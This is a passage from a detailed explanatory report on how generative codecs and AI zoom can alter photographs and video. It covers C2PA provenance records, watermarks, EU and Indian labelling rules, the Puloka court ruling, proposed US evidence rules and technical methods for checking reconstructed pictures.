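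The platform could still warn viewers in advance. Version 2.4 has a separate assertion for disclosing an AI model, which must include the model's type and may include its name and an identifier. C2PA intends it for models that generated or modified the content, but a platform might use it to disclose that a file needs a generative decoder and to identify the expected one. That would be more useful to a viewer than "transcoded" alone, although the viewer's device might use a different decoder.

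For a face-reenactment call, "digital capture" describes what the sender's camera records but not the frames that the receiver's generator draws. "Virtual recording" allows for generated elements but implies a virtual event, and the conversation was real. Someone who screen-records the call could use another IPTC type, screenCapture, which correctly describes how the file was made but does not show that a network drew the face.

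Since version 2.3, Content Credentials have also covered live video, which C2PA presents as a feature for broadcasting and streaming. If a call service adopted it, the sender's device could sign the stream as it went out, and the receiver could check that nobody had altered the portrait or the motion data on the way. The signature would not show that the generator had drawn the caller's mouth correctly or that the caller was the person at the camera.

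### Finding a lost manifest

When a platform strips a manifest or changes the bytes, software may still find the original record through a soft binding. This can be an invisible watermark, which hides an identifier in the picture or sound itself, or a fingerprint, a code calculated from how the content looks or sounds. The signer first stores a copy of the manifest in a repository. A viewer's software can then read the watermark or recalculate the fingerprint and search the repository for a match.

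A manifest found in this way usually fails the hash check, because its hard binding is a hash of the original file. C2PA tells developers to expect such failures. The match therefore shows that the picture probably came from a signed file, but not that the two are identical. If the match comes from a fingerprint alone, C2PA recommends that a person review it, since fingerprints find near matches as well as exact ones. Signers who use watermarks can also store a fingerprint in the manifest, so that software can detect a watermark copied onto an unrelated picture.

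In one scenario in the implementation guidance, an attacker takes a citizen journalist's signed video of old unrest, removes the manifest, signs the video himself and passes it off as recent. His signature is cryptographically sound. A news producer who is suspicious of the video looks it up by its soft binding and finds the journalist's manifest, which has an earlier time-stamp. The lookup can expose the attacker only because the journalist stored her manifest in a repository before he signed.

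Soft bindings are much less useful for catching a miscompression, because they are designed to ignore small changes. Suppose a fingerprint divides a twelve-megapixel photograph into 64 blocks of 187,500 pixels and records whether each block is brighter or darker than the whole picture. If the stroke that separates an 8 from a 6 covers 300 pixels and the decoder changes each of them by 100 brightness steps, the block's average moves by 0.16 of a step. The fingerprint will almost certainly stay the same, and the repository will return the manifest of the genuine photograph.

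Someone who then compares the two pictures could notice the wrong digit, but only if the repository or publisher still shows the original at a readable size. Even then, some people would miss it, as some of Hofer and Böhme's participants did with the Paris crowd.

### Watermarks and neural codecs

A neural codec can remove a watermark because the watermark has to be nearly invisible, and a codec saves space by discarding what people are unlikely to miss. JPEG does this too, but watermark designers know which patterns JPEG discards and can hide the identifier elsewhere. A neural decoder redraws every pixel, and its designers may have trained it to produce typical photographic texture instead of the exact texture that held the watermark.

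A 100-bit watermark identifier would take up only 0.2 per cent of a 5.6-kilobyte picture, so the file has room for it. But the decoder can't recover an identifier that the encoder dropped, and training an encoder only for small files and good-looking pictures doesn't reward keeping the identifier.

C2PA does not promise that watermarks will survive re-encoding. In its deployment guidance, C2PA says that watermarks are meant to outlast screenshots and re-recording but that people can sometimes remove or fake them, and it gives no survival rates for neural codecs. C2PA also keeps a public list of approved soft-binding algorithms. Each entry must name the algorithm, state whether it is a watermark or a fingerprint, list the media it works on, and give a contact and a link to a description. Entries do not have to include which codecs a watermark survives, so a publisher would have to ask the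 developer or run its own tests.

Two results from 2026 bear indirectly on the question. Fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in the enhanced still from Minneapolis that spread online, so a watermark can remain readable in a shared picture. This is one picture, though, and nothing suggests it had passed through a neural codec. In speech, Kim and colleagues retrained the DAC codec to keep the cues a fake-speech detector needs. They did not test watermarks, but the result suggests that a neural codec can be trained to keep a signal listeners don't notice.

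A face-reenactment codec would do more damage to a watermark in the video itself. The sender does not transmit the later frames, so a watermark in them never leaves the sender's device. A watermark in the opening portrait might reach the receiver, but the generator then moves and redraws the portrait's features for every frame. The receiver's software would probably have to add a watermark after drawing the frames, and that watermark would identify the software rather than the camera that recorded the caller.

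A watermark's survival also has a drawback. If the watermark in the square photograph survived the codec, software would link the re-encoded picture, which shows a 6, to the manifest for the original, which shows an 8. The viewer would see a genuine record from the bystander's phone beside a number plate that the phone never recorded.

### What the coalition promises and what viewers see

According to C2PA's explainer, Content Credentials show whether the record is well formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a signer on a known trust list, but can't show whether the content is "true, accurate or factual". The record may also be incomplete, since people can edit a file with software that does not update the record. The core specification does not establish who the human author was, although extensions can add an identity. C2PA also accepts that a publisher may have reason to remove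 the details of capture and editing and leave only its own information.

C2PA's advice on files without credentials is less consistent. In the explainer, it says that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has credentials. In the deployment guidance, it tells organizations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". The explainer's advice is fairer to genuine photographs that a platform has re-encoded, because the manifest may be missing only as a result of the platform's processing.

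*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short white paper by outside researchers based on a longer technical study, calls C2PA promising but warns that it could mislead users, platforms and policymakers who rely on it too early. The paper advises against using C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The decoder problem is another reason for caution in these uses, because it would remain even if every check were implemented correctly.

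Adoption is growing from a small base. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 and had certified 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest. According to C2PA's *News* page, TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026. Certification shows that a product creates or reads manifests correctly and meets security requirements. It does not cover what a decoder generates.

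The deployment guidance names YouTube, LinkedIn and a US Defense Department media library as services that display Content Credentials. It recommends a small "Cr" icon that opens a panel with the provenance record, and a plain explanation beside the icon because most people will not know the standard. The panel for the photograph of the square could show the phone, the platform and the word "transcoded". Unless the platform had added a warning about the decoder, nothing in the panel would give a viewer reason to doubt the 6.

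## How do regulators and courts separate editing from synthesis?

The European Union and India require marks or labels on synthetic media, but both exempt technical steps such as compression if they preserve the content's meaning. American courts have no such list of exemptions and instead ask whether an exhibit is what the party offering it claims and whether a reliable method produced it. Generative decoders fit poorly into both systems because the same program can preserve the meaning of one photograph and change that of another.

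### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes two duties that matter for recordings. Under Article 50(2), providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, must make sure that synthetic sound, pictures, video and text carry a detectable, machine-readable mark. Under Article 50(4), deployers, the organizations and professionals who use a system, must tell their audience when a picture, video or sound recording is a deep fake.

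Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) interpret these duties but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a provider may mark content with watermarks, metadata or signed provenance records, but doesn't have to keep a history of changes. The same mark could therefore mean that a model generated a whole scene or that it redrew one face in the background.

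Article 50(2) exempts AI systems that assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and certain systems authorized for law enforcement. Standard editing prepares existing content for publication without generating new content. Editing stops being standard when a material change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent." Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the case, and the European Commission gives examples of alterations that do and do not qualify.

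| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Technical compression and format conversion that leave the meaning intact | Removing, replacing or inserting people or objects so that the meaning changes |
| Noise reduction, and sharpening for clarity | Replacing a face or substantially modifying it |
| Rescaling a video clip | Altering a person's body shape or skin colour |
| Filling in pixels for a new aspect ratio or for clarity | Realistic video of events that did not occur |
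| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Composite pictures that change how people, objects or events appear |

Most entries on the left are operations, and most on the right are results. An engineer can say in advance which operation a program performs, but a neural network performing an operation on the left can produce a result on the right.

### A codec that removes people from a crowd

When HiFiC compressed the Paris photograph, some of the people on the steps vanished. Its provider might first argue that Article 50(2) does not apply to codecs. The European Commission excludes AI systems that transmit data without alteration, and output that merely reproduces existing content. But a lossy codec alters the picture, and a decoder that draws new faces does more than reproduce existing content. The provider would then have to rely on the exemptions, which depend on whether the missing people change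 the photograph's meaning.

The guidelines give reasons both for and against requiring a mark. In their section on deep fakes, removing a passer-by from the background is an example of a change that may be insignificant, but substantial AI editing of a news photograph's background may affect how authentic it seems. A tourist's picture with a few strangers missing would probably need no mark. The same picture would probably need one if a newspaper published it as evidence of how many people attended a protest, even though the decoder receives the same bits in both cases.

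If a system makes both minor and substantial changes, the marking duty covers only the outputs with substantial ones, but the provider has to choose a marking method before either kind of output exists. The European Commission expects that method to distinguish manipulated content accurately from other content, which marking every decoded picture would not do, though it would be simpler.

The viewer's device would also have to add the mark. Nobody looks at the compressed file, and a decoder on that device, controlled by the phone or browser maker, produces the picture people see. The duty would extend beyond generative codecs, because the exemption depends on what changed in the picture, not on how engineers trained the network. JPEG AI's developers trained it for fidelity, yet it erased a red wind sock in Hofer and Böhme's study.

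### A face-reenactment call

When both callers are who they appear to be, the provider of a reenactment codec has a good argument that the codec does not alter the meaning of its input, because the generated face smiles when the caller smiles. The European Commission exempts a similar case, assistive technology that gives a person with a disability a synthetic voice, because the system only transforms authentic human input. The argument is weaker if the generator produces the wrong mouth shape for a disputed word, or if the software turns the caller's eyes towards someone she was not looking at.

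If that argument failed, the provider could turn to a special rule for content generated in real time and consumed immediately, as in video games and virtual reality. Such content may go unmarked if nobody records, stores or passes it on, marking is not technically feasible, and the people exposed to it know that AI generated it.

A reenactment call would have trouble meeting these conditions. The call is live, but a participant can record it, and the provider cannot know in advance who will. Marking also looks feasible, because the receiver's software could watermark each finished frame before displaying it. Telling the callers would be easy, since the European Commission accepts a notice for the whole session. A notice would also be the most useful of these measures to the callers, because they would learn that they were not watching camera footage.

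A puppeteered call would fail the test of unaltered meaning because it shows someone who is not there. It could use the same software and type of data as an honest call, with only the person at the camera being different.

### A learned zoom that alters a face

For a zoom feature, the phone maker is the provider. The exempt list includes sharpening and filling in pixels for clarity, and a 100x zoom could be described as either. But standard editing does not include generating new content, and Google promises new pixels and details the sensor could not capture. The phone maker would do better to argue that the alteration is not substantial.

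That argument is harder to make for a face, because substantial facial modification needs a mark. The European Commission sets no numerical threshold. It considers the format, the type of media, the style, and whether the changes affect meaning or intent. A zoomed face might go unmarked if it still clearly belongs to the same person, but it should not if that person's friends would take it for someone else.

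The list in the guidelines includes skin colour. Qiu and colleagues found that people tended to see African faces as lighter after heavy neural compression. Nobody had set those codecs to lighten skin, but the example in the guidelines describes a change to the picture, whatever caused it. A learned zoom with the same bias would raise the same problem. Google avoids some of this risk by not applying its diffusion model to people, and the Content Credentials it attaches could serve as a mark for the rest of the picture. Neither list includes a zoom that sharpens a number plate into the wrong digits, although that could change the meaning of the photograph more than a slightly altered face would.

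The word "style" also makes it unclear whether some ordinary processing is exempt. In 2025 YouTube processed Shorts to remove noise and blur, which is normally exempt. But one creator had chosen a 1980s camcorder for its look, so removing the grain arguably changed the style of his clip. On a strict reading, the same filter would require a mark on his video but not on one from someone who just had a poor camera.

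### When a reconstruction becomes a deep fake

The Act separately defines a deep fake as a picture, video or sound recording that AI generated or altered, that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and that people would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The deployer must disclose that the content is AI-generated or altered in a way people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark is not enough.

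The test does not require intent to deceive. The European Commission calls it an objective assessment that considers the context, the message and what the foreseeable audience expects. The term "existing persons" also covers people who could plausibly exist, so an invented stranger in a real crowd can count.

The guidelines distinguish authenticity, which is whether content is what it purports to be in its source or creation process, from truthfulness, which is whether it is factually correct. Because the definition of a deep fake joins the two with "or", content that falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful might qualify. An honest reenactment call is truthful about what the caller said and did, but it looks like camera footage even though a neural network generated it. On a literal reading, a company that held its meetings this way would be producing deep fakes.

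The Commission would probably resist that reading, since its guidelines list file compression among the technical changes that may matter little to a viewer. However, one of its examples of a deep fake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees. That video could look the same, frame by frame, as a live call in which the same executive's image is reenacted. Examining the frames alone would not establish that she was speaking to her staff live.

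The Commission does not consider a radio broadcast a deep fake if AI has only adjusted the volume, reduced noise or compressed the sound without altering the words or the way the speakers talk. By that standard, genuine speech from a neural codec would usually need no label, even if a detector classified it as synthetic.

Many people who alter recordings have no duty to label them. The Act does not cover purely personal, non-professional use, and a platform that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer. If a private user in Europe had made the enhanced Minneapolis still, that person would not have had to disclose the alteration. The provider's mark would have been the remaining safeguard, and a watermark of that kind did help fact-checkers identify the picture.

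### India's test of substance and good faith

India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026 to cover synthetic media, and the changes took effect ten days later. They apply to sound and pictures created or altered by computer that appear real and show a person or event in a way viewers are likely to mistake for the real thing. Services that let people make such material must label it. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer.

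The definition excludes routine or good-faith editing, and the official text lists compression and noise reduction among the examples. The exclusion applies only if the processing does not materially alter, distort or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original. A codec that deletes people from a crowd would therefore be treated much as it would be in Europe, and its engineers' good faith would not exempt it if the loss were material.

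Good faith matters more in borderline cases. Suppose one person deliberately removes a man from a photograph by re-encoding it at lower and lower bitrates until the decoder drops him, while another person's messaging app drops him by accident. The two files could be identical. Under the Indian text, the deliberate removal is hard to describe as routine or in good faith, even if the man was unimportant to the scene. The evidence of bad faith would be in the first person's messages or discarded attempts, not in the published picture.

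India's system also creates a problem for honest uploaders. Someone whose phone or messaging app used a neural codec without telling them would truthfully declare that a photograph was not synthetic. If the platform checked that declaration with a deepfake detector, the detector might well flag the photograph. Most of the nine detectors that Cannas and colleagues tested flagged heavily compressed JPEG AI pictures. The detector's score would conflict with the uploader's declaration, and neither would establish whether the substance of the photograph had changed.

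### Washington v. Puloka

The first prominent court ruling on AI enhancement concerned a video in the case of Joshua Puloka, who faced three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting outside a bar in Washington state. He said he had tried to calm a fight, fired in self-defence, and hit two bystanders by accident. A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the original recording was already in evidence. The defence also wanted the jury to see a version that a videographer had processed with an ordinary editing program and Topaz Video AI, a commercial upscaler.

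The defence's expert said the original video was low-resolution and heavily blurred, and that the software had scaled it up, sharpened it and smoothed its edges. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, Puloka also argued that video producers generally accepted the tool. His lawyers called the objections exaggerated and said what mattered was that the new version faithfully depicted the original.

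On cross-examination, the defense's expert could not say which videos the software was trained on or whether it used generative AI. According to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the software had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, added information that was not in the original, and removed some that was.

The pixel count alone doesn't explain the outcome. Puloka's video had sixteen times as many pixels as the original recording, so at least 15 of every 16 were new, but that would also be true of the conventional enlargement that forensic analysts accept. Bilinear interpolation, a conventional method, fills the gap between pixels with values of 10 and 50 with 20, 30 and 40. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and it uses only pixels from the recording. The upscaler's new pixels also depended on training videos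 that nobody in court could identify. Google's 100x zoom saves about 100 pixels for each one recorded, a higher ratio than in Puloka's video.

On 29 March 2024, Judge McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington follows the *Frye* test, which requires a party offering a novel scientific technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The central dispute was whether that community was video producers or forensic video analysts. The court chose the analysts and found that they had not reviewed the method, could not reproduce it and did not generally accept it. The video also failed the state's reliability rule for expert testimony because there was no evidence of validation testing.

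The court then weighed the video's usefulness against the risk of misleading the jury. It wrote that the output "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and that a dispute over the model would become a trial within the trial. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* quotes the finding that the tool "created false image detail". KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reported that both sides had to use the original video. The jury convicted Puloka that May, and the court sentenced him to life without parole.

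The ruling depended on having a recording from before a neural network altered the footage. The iPhone had already processed and compressed that recording, but neither side treated this as a reason to doubt it. If a phone used a generative codec to save the only copy, no earlier version would exist, and excluding the reconstruction would leave the jury with no footage.

### What later cases add

*Puloka* is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts. Resch found that, as of December 2025, no appellate court had reversed it and no published American decision had approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence. The lack of such decisions shows little about how often this video reaches a jury, because an opponent has to recognize the enhancement before objecting to it.

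A more recent ruling concerned openly synthetic material. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) links to a report that an Arizona court overturned a sentence in a case with an AI-generated victim video. Such a video raises the question of what may influence a judge at sentencing, not whether a camera recorded the scene.

Under federal Rule 1003, a duplicate is usually as admissible as the original, and Rule 1001 defines a duplicate as a copy that "accurately reproduces the original". Resch also argues that a generative upscaler's output does not meet that definition and should count as a computer reconstruction, whose reliability the party offering it must prove. A generatively compressed copy of a surviving photograph seems open to the same objection.

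The Federal Rules of Evidence are less helpful when only the compressed file survives. Rule 1001 treats readable output from electronic data as an original if it accurately reflects the data. But two decoders, both working as designed, could read the same file and display a digit on a van as an 8 in one case and a 6 in the other, and the data would not show which was correct.

### The American proposals

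The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has worked on two AI proposals. One, Rule 707, concerns evidence acknowledged to be machine-made, such as a program's opinion that two faces match. A human expert who gave that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, the federal reliability test for expert testimony, but a party might avoid the test by presenting the program's output without an expert.

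The first draft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 applied the Rule 702 standards to machine-generated output and exempted basic scientific instruments, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

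Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The committee preferred a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence". The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and the other side would have to receive notice. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could replace the expert only in exceptional circumstances.

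The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a neural decoder because it predicts pixels. But the rule covers only evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A witness who says that a man was holding a phone is not giving an expert opinion, so an ordinary photograph from a neural codec would probably fall outside the rule. An enhanced video like Puloka's, which an expert had to explain, would be much more likely to be covered.

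In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment and to consult technical experts first. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee also declined to act in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The other proposal, draft Rule 901(c), concerns suspected deepfakes. Under the present Rule 901, the party offering an exhibit needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims, and a knowledgeable witness can usually supply that. Under the draft, a party alleging that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the exhibit was more likely than not authentic.

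The first step is meant to stop parties from disputing genuine recordings without grounds. Furman cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, a 2021 case in which a court overturned a judgment because a defence lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The draft would also make an honest witness's testimony less decisive, because someone who was present can still mistake a good fake for a genuine recording.

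A detector result would be weak evidence of fabrication. A flag may mean only that a genuine recording has passed through a neural codec, and most flags are false positives when fakes are rare.

The other signs of fabrication have a similar weakness. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists those proposed in September by Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter: missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained compression artifacts, the absence of the native file, gaps in the chain of custody, and known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the evidence. A genuine clip saved from social media may have lost its metadata and native file. If its owner also used a phone with a generative zoom, an opponent could point to several items on the list without any evidence of deceit.

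It is also unclear how the draft would treat a miscompression. It covers items that generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part", and it defines generative AI as a system that imitates the characteristics of its input data to create "derived synthetic content". That description fits a generative decoder well. "Fabricated" suggests a deliberate act, but the text doesn't require one. If the van's plate showed a 6 where the original had an 8, the photograph would still be authentic evidence that a van stood in the square, but it would be wrong as proof of the plate number. The only question under the present rule would be whether the photograph was what the party offering it claimed.

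The committee has hesitated partly because it has seen so few cases. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents said a party had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Brinsa points out that this count excludes fakes nobody questioned. One response concerned a Texas prosecution in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication became public at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI was involved, and if it was not, draft Rule 901(c) would not have applied.

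At the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Until a new rule takes effect, federal judges will apply the same low standard of authenticity to a photograph from a generative decoder as to any other photograph.

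## What must be kept for a reconstructed picture to be checked?

The court in *Washington v. Puloka* could exclude the enhanced video because the iPhone recording behind it still existed. Checking a reconstructed picture requires something from before the reconstruction: the earlier picture, data from which software can recover it, or a signed hash that identifies it. Researchers have developed ways to keep each of these. They have also tried using only the received file, which shows where a picture is doubtful but can't be used to correct it.

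### Storing a way back to the unaltered photograph

A camera processor usually runs its generative steps last and normally throws away the picture it had before them. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing in the photograph's metadata a small neural network that turns the final picture back into the earlier one.

The network has two parts. An encoder, Φ, reads the final picture y and produces 64 numbers for each pixel. A very small decoder, Θ, takes those numbers and the pixel's position (i, j) and outputs a correction, which the software subtracts:

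x̂ = y − Θ(i, j, Φ(y))

If a zoom model has brightened a pixel from 90 to 140, the decoder should output 50, the amount the model added. Engineers train the encoder and decoder in advance on pairs of pictures from before and after the generative step. When someone takes a photograph, the phone briefly holds both versions, so it can adjust the decoder to that one photograph in 1,000 short rounds of training. The training rewards only closeness to the earlier picture, so it doesn't push the network to add realistic detail. The encoder takes up 127 kilobytes and the decoder 53, and both fit in an ordinary JPEG or HEIC file.

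To find out how much the stored data helps, Masud and colleagues compared their method with a far larger, 64-megabyte network that reconstructed the earlier picture from the final one alone. Scores are in decibels of PSNR, the standard pixel measure, with the rough size of a typical error on the 255-step brightness scale in brackets.

| What the generative step did | Stored network | Large network without stored data |
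|---|---|---|
| Enlarged a photograph fourfold | 33.0 dB (6 steps) | 32.3 dB (6 steps) |
| Enlarged text fourfold | 31.3 dB (7 steps) | 27.2 dB (11 steps) |
| Brightened a dark photograph | 36.3 dB (4 steps) | 23.0 dB (18 steps) |

The stored data hardly mattered for ordinary zoomed photographs. It mattered most for dark scenes, because a brightened picture contains no record of how dark the scene had been. In one example, the zoom model had changed GQB on a number plate to 608, and the recovered picture closely matched the plate before the change. The researchers picked the text examples by hand, so these examples don't show how often recovery succeeds. An average over all pixels also reveals little about the few that make up a digit.

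In the zoom test, the picture treated as authentic was itself the output of a neural network trained for accuracy rather than realism. On a real phone, the method would recover the input to the generative step, which may already have gone through learned noise reduction, not the original sensor readings.

The 1,000 rounds took about three seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and nobody has timed them on a phone. The method needs less space than storing the difference between the two versions as a JPEG. For twelve-megapixel pictures, it reached 35.1 decibels with 180 kilobytes, while the JPEG reached 27.4 decibels at the same size and 34.7 decibels with 416 kilobytes.

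The comparison leaves out a simpler option for zoom, keeping the small picture that went into the zoom model. In the twelve-megapixel test, that picture had about 750,000 pixels, or roughly 190 kilobytes as a JPEG at two bits per pixel. At 100x on a Pixel 10 Pro, the crop has only 120,000 pixels, which lossless compression would reduce to about 180 kilobytes. A phone could store the recorded pixels in the space the network needs. The network makes more sense for night photographs, where the input picture is full-sized.

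Masud and colleagues leave protecting the metadata to others. A forger could swap the stored network for one that "recovers" a different number plate, unless the phone's signature also covers the metadata. Many platforms also strip metadata when they re-encode a picture, and even if the network survived, re-encoding would have changed the pixels it was fitted to. So the method helps someone who has the camera's own file, but probably not someone who saved the picture from social media.

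### Letting the viewer choose

Someone who receives a compressed image doesn't have the original to fit a correction to. Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues at Google (2022) took a different route in *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator*, which describes the adjustable codec mentioned earlier. The codec's decoder takes the compressed file and a number, β, which the viewer can set between 0, for the output closest to the original, and 2.56, for the most realistic. During training, they drew β at random and used it to weight the penalty for unrealistic output, so one decoder learned the whole range.

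Moving from the faithful end to the realistic end lowered accuracy by about 1 to 1.5 decibels, which is 26 to 41 per cent more squared error. Theory predicts a doubling for perfect realism, and the increase was well below that partly because neither end is a true extreme. Even at β = 0 the output was more realistic and slightly less accurate than that of a codec trained only for accuracy, so the "faithful" setting may still contain a little synthesized texture. Decompression ran at 9.7 megapixels a second on a 2017 data-centre processor, so a phone photograph would take a little over a second.

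A viewer who switches between the two settings can see which details depend on the decoder. The doubtful digit on the van would be a crisp 6 in one setting and a smudge in the other. The smudge wouldn't mislead the viewer, but it wouldn't show that the digit was an 8, and a viewer who suspects nothing has no reason to switch.

At very small sizes, even the faithful setting produces pictures far from the original. *CoD* (2025) describes a diffusion codec in which the number of decoding steps serves the same purpose as β. At 0.0039 bits per pixel, or about 6 kilobytes for a twelve-megapixel photograph, 25 steps gave the most realistic pictures and a single step gave the most accurate. The single-step pictures scored 19.6 decibels, a typical error of about 27 brightness levels.

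Receivers can also add realism to files that weren't designed for it. The method in *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) works on the output of existing codecs without changing the file. It lowers accuracy by about 3 decibels, which matches the doubling of mean squared error expected in theory. Anyone who wants the more accurate picture can still use the ordinary decoder. But a messaging app could also start inventing detail in pictures whose senders had chosen a codec that doesn't.

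### Keeping the original within reach

Hofer and Böhme open their user study with an invented case. A photojournalist sends pictures of a Paris protest through a messaging app, and her colleague in London reports a small crowd. They find out what went wrong only when they compare their copies. The researchers suggest a button that shows a picture as the sender saw it, which would have let the colleague make that comparison before he wrote the story.

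Sending the original with every compressed copy would defeat the purpose of compression, but sending it only on request adds little data. The twelve-megapixel photograph needs 255 kilobytes with HiFiC and 1.9 megabytes as a JPEG. If one recipient in a hundred asks for the JPEG, the average sent per recipient rises by 19 kilobytes to 274, which is still about 86 per cent less than sending everyone the JPEG.

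But somebody has to keep the original in the meantime. If it stays on the sender's phone, the button stops working when the sender deletes the picture or loses the phone. If the platform keeps it, the platform pays for storage and holds details that the sender may not have wanted to hand over. The recipient also has to trust that the file that arrives later is the one the sender had at the time. The app could let the recipient check this by sending a 32-byte hash of the original with the compressed copy, since a substitute would not match it.

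With the opposite view, "as received", the photojournalist's app would have run the decoder before sending and shown her the steps without the crowd. This works only if the app uses the same decoder, settings and random noise as the recipient's device will. Matching them is manageable for JPEG AI, which has few decoders, but not for face video, where receivers choose their own generators.

### Maps of where the decoder guessed

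Software could instead mark the doubtful parts of the received picture. The usual method is to run a generative model several times with different random noise and see where the results disagree. *FixAnything* (2026), a paper on repairing rendered 3D scenes, tests this with five runs. The quarter of the pixels where the runs agreed most scored 25.7 decibels against the true picture, while the quarter where they agreed least scored 14.4, which means its squared error was about thirteen times as large.

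A map of disagreement doesn't tell a viewer how much disagreement is too much. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction. They take calibration photographs for which the true high-resolution version is known and upscale them from smaller copies. For each possible threshold, they look only at the pixels that the map would mark as trustworthy, find the worst error among them in each photograph, and average these worst errors. Then they pick the highest threshold for which

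(sum of the worst errors + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration photographs, 3 is the largest possible error on their scale, and α is the error that the user will accept. The extra 3 allows for the worst possible result on the next picture. On average, the worst error in the trusted area of a new picture then stays at or below α, whichever model did the upscaling.

The guarantee applies only to an average, so with α = 0.1, one picture in thirty could be as wrong as the scale allows if the other twenty-nine were perfect. It also assumes that new pictures resemble the calibration set and that the model hasn't trained on that set. If 100 of the 300 calibration pictures were in the training data, the limit would rise by about half.

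The masks can also be too broad to use. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) compares a new method with this one and finds that the older masks cover almost the whole image because they guard against the single worst pixel. The new method lets a user set the share of failures that the mask may miss, which is closer to what a doctor or an investigator would want to decide. *CHEM* (2025) reports a similar contrast for one astronomical picture, where an ordinary uncertainty map was spread over 98 per cent of the image, while a map built to find invented structures was concentrated on 1.5 to 2.7 per cent.

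A deeper weakness of repeated decoding is that all the runs can agree on a wrong answer. If the file leaves a 60 per cent chance of an 8 and a 40 per cent chance of a 6, five independent runs will all show the same digit about 9 per cent of the time. Real decoders may agree more often. Hofer and Böhme reran CDC with new noise, which did not remove its miscompressions, and Agustsson and colleagues found that feeding random noise to a GAN decoder made no difference to the pictures. A map of disagreement between runs would be blank for that decoder, however much detail it had synthesized.

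The sender's software can measure the error by comparing the decoded picture with the original, instead of estimating it. It could use one bit for each block of 32 by 32 pixels to mark whether the block differs too much, which would add 1.5 kilobytes to a twelve-megapixel photograph. The software would again have to know the recipient's decoder, and somebody would have to define "too much" to include a changed digit but not rearranged grass.

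### Signing before the processing

Comparing a reconstructed picture with an earlier one helps only if the earlier one is genuine. Some devices attach Content Credentials, a signed record of a picture's origin, at capture. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) lists among them the Leica M11-P, Nikon Z9, Canon EOS R5 Mark II and Google's Pixel phones from the Pixel 8 on. A signature on the finished picture also covers any detail a network invented, so a camera could instead sign the sensor readings before any network processes them.

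Checking that signature requires the exact sensor readings. For a 12-megapixel picture at 12 bits per pixel, these take up 18 megabytes, about ten times the size of the JPEG and seventy times the size of the generative file. In practice, the photographer would keep the readings and could show them to a court or an editor, but the public could not check the picture.

A signature on the sensor readings shows only what reached the sensor. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) reports that a photograph of a deepfake, taken with a camera app that implements C2PA, passed verification. *Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask* (2025) describes a camera with a programmable mask in place of a lens. The mask's pattern is specific to the camera and the moment, and the raw measurement fits that pattern better than others. The paper tests this by matching each measurement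 against 15 patterns. A deepfake shown on a screen in front of this camera would presumably pass too.

Phones already contain much of the necessary hardware. Succinct's *Introducing ZCAM* describes a camera app that combines a phone's protected key storage with attestation services and provenance standards. The company, which sells cryptographic proof technology, concedes that none of these components is perfect on its own.

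### Proving that a picture derives from a signed one

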